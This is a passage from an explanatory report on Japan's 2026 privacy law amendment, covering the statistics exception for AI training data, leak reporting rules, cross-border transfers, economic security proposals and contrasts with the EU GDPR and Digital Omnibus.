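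Search engines matter here because nobody will write to the people in the records. If a hospital puts its notice behind a login or blocks search engines from the page, patients will find it only if they already know where to look. If the page is searchable, a patient can search for the hospital and see which developers have received records from it, and a journalist could search for a developer and find all its suppliers. Companies would also find it harder to hide a deal in a long privacy policy.

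The page will be less useful for information that a developer copies from the public web. A patient knows which hospital to search for, but someone whose illness was mentioned in an old forum thread won't know which developer copied it. The two houses asked the Commission to keep track of the notices and to publish information itself. A central list of all the notices would be the simplest way to do this, and would help that person more than separate pages.

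Searchable pages could also help hackers choose targets and could reveal business secrets, as some people warned before the bill existed. The draft leaves some of that risk in place, which is right in this case.

The staff's diagrams show the Act's existing rights applying to both routes, so someone who finds a notice can ask a hospital to stop providing their data, or ask a developer to stop using or erase it. The Act normally requires a reason for such a request, such as unlawful handling, so this isn't a general right to opt out. The right will also be hard to use if the hospital has removed the names, because the developer may be unable to tell which records belong to the person asking.

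### Agreements and contractors

The sharing route requires a written agreement. The staff also think it is "desirable" for the provider to check and record what the recipient intends to make, which data items it needs, and what arrangements it has to protect them.

This part is only a recommendation, so a provider wouldn't lose the exception just for skipping it. But without a record of these checks, it would struggle to show due care if the recipient misused the data. Larger companies will probably treat the recommendation as compulsory. A small clinic may take "desirable" to mean optional and learn only during a Commission investigation that it needed the records.

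The draft does not change the Act's main rules for contractors. The staff add that the ban on going beyond the contracted work will also apply when the contractor is a public body.

To get the lighter duties, a contractor that only follows instructions will have to promise, among other things, to tell its client promptly about any leak. Today a contractor and its client may each report the same leak to the Commission. A data-entry firm with the lighter duties, for example, would normally only have to inform its client, which knows whose records are involved and could better judge the harm.

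This gives the client a reason to choose the contract terms carefully. If the firm finds on a Friday that it sent a file to the wrong address and does not tell the client until Wednesday, the client loses most of the time it has for its own report. The Commission's rules could set a deadline for telling the client, but the parties can also write one into the contract.

### Lighter reporting of small leaks

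A business must already report a leak to the Commission if the leak involves sensitive information, could cause financial loss or may result from wrongdoing such as hacking, even if only one person is affected. It must also report any other leak that involves more than 1,000 people. The first report is usually due within three to five days and the final one normally within 30 days. In most cases the business must also notify the people concerned.

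As a result, the Commission receives many reports about very small incidents. According to Rijo, 84% concern a single person. If a pharmacist hands a customer someone else's prescription, the pharmacy has leaked sensitive information and has to send both reports, even if the customer returns it five minutes later.

The staff propose easing reporting in two ways for businesses whose systems and procedures have passed a check by an outside body, such as an accredited privacy organisation. These businesses could skip the quick report, within limits that the rules will set. They could also submit their final reports in batches at regular intervals for cases where they gave or sent one person's data to the wrong recipient. A chain of pharmacies might then send one list every few months instead of dozens of separate forms.

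This seems a sensible use of a small regulator's time. The Commission may even learn more from a list than from separate reports, because it could see at once that one branch makes the same mistake every week. The drawback is that if a new computer system is printing the wrong names on envelopes, the Commission might not hear about it until months later, after many one-person leaks.

Businesses will also be able to replace individual notices to people affected by a leak with some other measure where this would hardly weaken those people's protection. The staff's example is a leak of only a company's internal user IDs, which mean nothing to whoever obtained them. Watanabe suggests considering what leaked, who received it, whether they could match it with other information, and whether the people affected need to do anything to protect themselves. A file sent to a trusted business partner that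 has confirmed deleting it would be low-risk, but a leak of names, contact details and IDs to unknown recipients would not be.

Both houses asked the Commission to set out the exception's scope and criteria in its rules so that businesses, which have an interest in judging their own leaks harmless, do not apply it too broadly. Watanabe advises companies to keep a written record of each decision. The new standard will apply to leaks that happen after the main parts take effect.

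Reporting will become stricter in one respect, because companies and public bodies will also have to report when they illegally give personal data to a third party. The rule may not catch many brokers, since a company that sells names to criminals is unlikely to report itself. It should work better for companies that discover a mistake, such as a hospital that realises it sent records to a developer before publishing its notice. Companies that report themselves are also promised a smaller fine, which gives them another reason to do so.

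Hacking is a much larger problem than misplaced prescriptions. The Commission counted 166 reports of unauthorised access in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The total number of people affected by leaks since April had reached about 260 million, more than twice Japan's population, because it counts people again each time their data leaks. Some of the October reports may be duplicates, since an attack on one contractor can lead to reports from the contractor and many of its clients. Even so, 22 of the October reports involved more than a million people each.

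The lighter rules for misdirected letters won't reduce these numbers, but they could free staff to deal with them. The government also plans a single reporting point under the National Cybersecurity Office, where companies would use a common form to report ransomware and similar attacks. It intends to introduce this together with new reporting duties under a separate cyber defence law.

The figures are also relevant to the statistics exception, which will let organisations make new copies of medical and other sensitive records. Each copy adds to the risk of theft. The case for deleting unnecessary names before a transfer looks stronger after the October reports than it did in May.

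### The position in early December

The 1 October draft appears to be the latest detailed proposal on the statistics exception, and the Commission doesn't seem to have opened a formal public consultation on it. Japanese agencies normally have to consult for at least 30 days before they adopt binding rules. The Commission's staff still have to deal with improper use, enforcement and the guidelines at later meetings.

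The Commission held a consultation on its existing guidelines for data security from 29 October to 27 November. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports in *個人情報保護委、安全管理の「手法の例示」に多要素認証など追加へ* (2026) that the Commission wants to add multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, to its examples of good practice. It also wants to limit the number of accounts with special privileges and tell businesses not to reuse passwords. These changes don't depend on the new law, but companies that receive data under the exception will also have to keep it secure.

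On 28 October the Commission also announced a study group on how national and local government bodies handle personal data, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. Departments tend to keep their data separately, and the group will consider whether this makes the data harder to use, including for AI. George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs the group. Its interim report is due in autumn 2027, so the report is unlikely to affect the first set of rules.

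A proposed change to Japan's economic security law could matter more to companies that plan to share sensitive data. The Thai news agency InfoQuest, citing Kyodo, reported on 5 October that organisations with very large collections of data would have to notify the state before passing sensitive personal data, such as medical histories, locations and fingerprints, to anyone else. The government worries that hostile actors abroad could use AI to exploit such data, and aims to submit a bill to the Diet in 2027.

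If the Diet passes it, a large hospital group using the sharing route might have to tell the government before making a transfer. During the debate on the privacy bill, the government refused to require advance screening of such transfers. It may now introduce a form of advance control for the largest ones, for reasons of national security rather than patients' privacy.

The start date is not yet set. The 2020 amendment took full effect almost two years after promulgation, and a similar gap would bring the new law's main parts into force in spring 2028, close to the deadline. An earlier date is possible, but the Commission still has to finish its rules, and businesses will then need time to write notices and change contracts.

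### The separate AI law

The government is also preparing to strengthen the AI law that the Diet passed in May 2025. On 27 November 2026 a government panel on AI strategy outlined a bill that would give the state more authority and introduce penalties, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government hopes to finalise the bill soon and submit it to the Diet.

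The AI law is mainly meant to promote the use of AI. It lets the government investigate and give guidance to companies that provide AI services, but these powers are weak. Under the outline, providers of advanced AI services would have to take steps to prevent cyberattacks. Jiji thinks the government has in mind OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

This bill is separate from the July law, though both involve AI and new penalties. The Act, which the independent Commission enforces, protects information about people. Its rules apply whether a company puts that information into a language model or a searchable paper filing system. The AI law concerns the technology and the companies that provide it, and the planned duty on cyberattacks would apply even if a provider's training data contained no information about people.

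A hospital that sold patients' records to a marketing company would therefore break the Act, whether or not AI was involved. If criminals used a chatbot to break into the same hospital, the chatbot's provider could face questions under the revised AI law about whether it had done enough to stop them. The hospital would still have to answer to the Commission for how well it had protected the records.

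## Foreign companies, data sent abroad and the contrast with European law

Most of the companies that build the largest AI models are outside Japan, so the July 2026 law would protect people in Japan rather poorly if it applied only within the country. Article 171 of the Act requires even foreign companies with no office in Japan to comply when they handle information about people in Japan in connection with selling goods or services there, wherever they handle it (Chambers, *Doing Business In*, 2026).

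A chatbot company in California has to follow the Act when it handles messages from its users in Osaka. PwC Legal Japan warns foreign companies that the new rules will apply to them too, and that complying with European law may not be enough.

The Act is harder to apply to training data. Suppose a developer in Brazil copies Japanese forum posts to train a model that it sells only to Brazilians. The Act doesn't seem to apply, even if the posts name people and describe their illnesses. If the developer later opens the model to users in Japan, it will presumably have to follow the Act for any posts it still holds, but it is less clear whether the original collection becomes unlawful. The Commission seems to take a broad view of the Act's reach. It sent its 2023 warning to two American OpenAI companies, and the warning covered sensitive information about people who had never used ChatGPT.

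### Sending records abroad

The government told the Diet that foreign businesses can use the statistics exception if they have arrangements to comply with Japanese law. Watanabe reports that the government also said the exception doesn't relax the Act's rules on sending data abroad.

Those rules are stricter than the rules for sharing data within Japan. A business normally needs people's consent specifically for sending their data to another country. It doesn't need this consent if the recipient is in a country whose protection the Commission has recognised, so far only the countries of the European Economic Area and Britain. The same exception applies if the recipient itself maintains protections equal to Japan's, for example under a contract with the sender or a certificate from an international scheme.

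If a hospital in Nagoya wants to use the sharing route to give scans to a developer in Toronto, it needs a contract that holds the developer to Japanese standards, in addition to the usual notices and agreement. Under the existing rules, the hospital must also check regularly how the developer handles the scans and whether Canadian law could interfere, and stop sending them if the developer can't comply with the contract. If the developer were in Nagoya, the hospital would have no duty to supervise it. Unless the Commission adapts these rules, the exception will take more work to use with a foreign developer.

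Watanabe doesn't record a separate government answer on training in overseas data centres, so companies have to work from the general rules. If a Japanese developer rents servers in Oregon and runs the training itself, the "cloud exception" may apply, and the developer would not count as having given the data to anyone. It would still have to keep the data secure, which includes finding out what American law lets the authorities do with it. If the developer instead pays a company in Oregon to clean the data and run the training, that company is a contractor. The Act treats contractors abroad much like other foreign recipients, so the company would have to meet the Japanese standard. The legal duties differ even if the data is on the same machines and equally easy to steal in both cases.

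### Fears of a "digital colony"

Members of several parties, including the Democratic Party for the People and Sanseito, raised concerns about foreign companies. Some feared that businesses linked to foreign intelligence services would obtain Japanese data. Others feared that Japan would become a "digital colony", presumably meaning that foreign companies would train models on data from Japanese hospitals and shops, and Japan would pay to use them.

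The government replied that the duty to keep data secure, along with cooperation with other ministries and foreign authorities, would prevent data from flowing abroad unchecked. It also said the state wouldn't supply its own data, which the companion bill covers, if doing so would harm the public interest. For now, it didn't plan to restrict foreign companies based on how their home countries treat Japanese companies.

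These answers address data escaping, not dependence on foreign developers. Foreign developers can use the exception if they meet the Japanese standard, and those with the most computing power are likely to benefit most from a large set of records. Limiting the exception to Japanese developers would also have had a drawback, since a hospital may reasonably want the best cancer software, whoever makes it.

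The answer on foreign governments is also rather weak. A developer's own government could order it to hand over the records, and a contract with a hospital in Nagoya wouldn't override that order. The hospital could stop sending records, but it couldn't get back the ones it had already sent. A company that secretly worked for an intelligence service could also produce the required paperwork. Removing names before the transfer would probably protect patients better than any promise from the recipient.

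Members also asked whether Japan needed a register of foreign agents like the one in the United States. Nippon.com reported on 2 November that the government is considering one (*Japan Mulling Registration System for Foreign Agents*, 2026). The American law mainly covers people who try to influence politics or public opinion for a foreign client, so a Japanese version wouldn't necessarily cover a company that only collects data.

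### Collecting a fine from abroad

The government said the Commission would serve an order to pay a fine on a foreign company through a consulate. If the company has assets in Japan, the authorities can seize them under the ordinary law on enforcing debts. The government admitted that collecting the fine will be hard if the company has no assets there.

A foreign company with many Japanese customers usually has assets that can be seized, such as a bank account or money that customers owe it. A broker that sells lists from abroad and takes payment in cryptocurrency may have none. The fine will therefore work best against companies that would probably have obeyed the Commission anyway. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company with no office in the EU, and have had the same trouble enforcing their fines.

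Under the sharing route, the Commission can at least pursue the Japanese provider, which may itself owe a fine if it was careless about a recipient that paid it. The collection route has no provider, so if a foreign developer copies sensitive posts from public websites to make statistics but then sells the posts unaltered, there may be nobody in Japan to hold responsible. The Commission could publicise the case and ask a foreign regulator for help, but might not be able to do much more.

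### A security plan that pulls the other way

On 16 January 2026, a week after the Commission published its plan to ease data sharing, a government panel on economic security set out ideas for controlling it. *経済安全保障推進法改正に関する提言骨子* (2026) covers ways to protect privately held data that matters to national security.

By October this had become a plan to require large holders of sensitive personal data to notify the state before passing it on. InfoQuest, citing Kyodo, reported that the requirement would probably cover several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals. The data would include genetic information, face recognition data and financial transactions. The government is also considering a system for deciding whether to allow a transfer, mainly on national security grounds. A panel was due to start discussing the details in late October, including penalties for organisations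 that avoid notifying.

The worry is that someone could use a large set of records to spy on or blackmail people, including those who make important decisions. For example, a foreign agency with a hospital's psychiatric records could look for a senior official among the patients.

An organisation could comply with both the security plan and the new privacy law, but the two rest on different ideas of what makes data dangerous. In the privacy debate, the government argued that sharing raw records was acceptable because the recipient would use them only for general findings. The security plan treats raw records as a risk whatever the recipient has promised to do with them, which is close to what critics of the exception had been saying about medical records.

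The plan would also apply when an organisation stores its data with an outside cloud service or data centre. The Act often doesn't treat this as giving the data to anyone, but under the security plan a hospital might have to notify the state first. Changing cloud provider could therefore be harder for a large hospital group than giving records to an AI developer would be for a small clinic. The panel also expects to discuss rules for cloud and data centre companies, and wants to avoid hindering their business unnecessarily.

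### The legal ground for AI training in Europe

Consent is one legal ground for using personal data under the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but AI developers often rely on "legitimate interests" instead. This ground lets a company use data that it needs for a legitimate purpose, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the company's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that developers already use this ground for training, although this practice has been legally disputed.

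PwC Legal Japan points out that the Act has no equivalent to European law's "legitimate interests" basis for giving personal data to a third party. However, A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* explains that a company using its own data generally needs no consent for a purpose it has told people about. A retailer in Tokyo that has announced such a purpose can train a sales model on its own purchase records, whereas a retailer in Paris that relies on legitimate interests must first weigh its customers' interests, and they can object.

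The EU is also trying to make training easier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR to say that companies can develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The member states resisted at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that their draft of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed the clause. But on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced a common position that includes the clause.

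None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) and must then negotiate with the Council. According to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the camps in the Parliament were still far apart in early October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though Germany's reported complaints were mostly about trade secrets and cookies. The privacy group noyb condemned the Council's decision in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*.

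Developers in Europe already train without consent, and the Council wants to give this firmer legal support, so Japan and Europe differ mainly in the conditions they set. Under the Council's text, a company would have to weigh people's interests, and people could object to any use of their data for AI, whatever legal ground the company relied on. The Japanese exception requires no such weighing and gives no general right to object, but it only allows the company to make statistics. It would not allow three retailers to predict which customers were about to move house, for example, while European law might, if the retailers could show that their interests weren't outweighed.

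The GDPR's concept of statistics is stricter on one point. Its preamble says that statistical results must be aggregate and nobody may use them to support decisions about a particular person. Japan's government gave the Diet no such clear answer about AI models. If Japan had copied the European wording, a developer could hardly use the exception to train a model for choosing between job applicants.

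Japan is stricter on coded data, which generally stays personal data as long as the organisation handing it over could match it with its own files. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states refused to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. But Cornelißen explains that another article in their text would partly have the same effect. Under that article, coded records wouldn't count as personal data for a recipient that couldn't tell whom they concerned, but they would count again if the recipient passed them to somebody who could.

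### Sensitive data

The gap is much wider for sensitive data. The GDPR bans the use of information on matters such as health, religion and ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Exceptions include cases where people have given explicit consent or have plainly made the information public themselves. Another exception covers research and statistics, but it must be based on EU or national law with suitable safeguards.

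The Council of the EU would add a narrow exception for AI, covering only sensitive data that ends up in a project incidentally. Its rotating presidency had suggested this limit in a paper for the member states, and the October text includes it. A developer couldn't set out to collect such data and would have to delete any it found. If deletion was technically impossible, the developer would have to stop the data from appearing in the model's answers or reaching others.

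The Council's proposal closely resembles what Japan's Commission demanded of OpenAI in 2023, but Japan has now gone further. A developer using the Japanese exception can deliberately collect public posts about people's illnesses, or ask a hospital for 40,000 patient files, as long as it needs the data to produce statistics. The Council's new exception for AI would cover neither project. A European hospital would need another legal basis for sharing the files, such as the patients' consent or a national law on medical research.

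The EU has also amended its AI Act, a separate law on AI systems, after a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* notes that the amendment permits some use of sensitive data too. The European Commission proposed this to help developers find and correct bias in their systems, a much narrower purpose than training a model on medical records.

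### The size of fines

The GDPR's highest fines are €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Japanese fine for a first violation equals what the violator received. If a company with a turnover of ¥1 trillion unlawfully sold patient records for ¥12 million, a European regulator could fine it up to ¥40 billion, more than 3,000 times the ¥12 million that Japan's Commission could impose.

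European regulators often impose fines far below the maximum, but unlike Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, they can fine a company that earned nothing from its violation or one whose poor security let hackers in.

### Europe's recognition of Japan

In January 2019 the European Commission decided that Japan's protection of personal data was essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies in the EU can therefore send personal data to businesses in Japan without the special contracts they would need for most other countries. Britain has a similar arrangement.

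Businesses that receive data this way must protect it under a set of Supplementary Rules as well as the Act, according to the Commission's 2025 overview for other government bodies. Under these rules, for example, a person's sexual orientation and trade union membership count as sensitive, and the business must keep to the purpose for which it received the data.

It is unclear whether any official body has said how the statistics exception affects the European decision. The overview dates from April 2025, before the exception became law. The House of Representatives committee's resolution touched on the subject only by asking the government to keep consistency with the GDPR in mind without discouraging AI research too much.

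The EU can suspend or withdraw its decision if protection in Japan falls too far, and must review it at least every four years. The last review ended in 2023, so the next should come in about 2027, probably before the exception takes effect. Withdrawal seems unlikely, since the EU doesn't require identical rules and its member governments want to make AI training easier. The hospital records are most likely to cause trouble, because Japan's rules on them have moved furthest from European law.

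Japan's Commission could avoid much of the trouble by amending the Supplementary Rules to keep European data out of the exception. If a clinic in Lyon sent a French patient's records to a hospital in Kyoto, the hospital would then need the patient's consent, or another exception, before giving them to a developer. It could still give developers its Japanese patients' records without the patients' consent.
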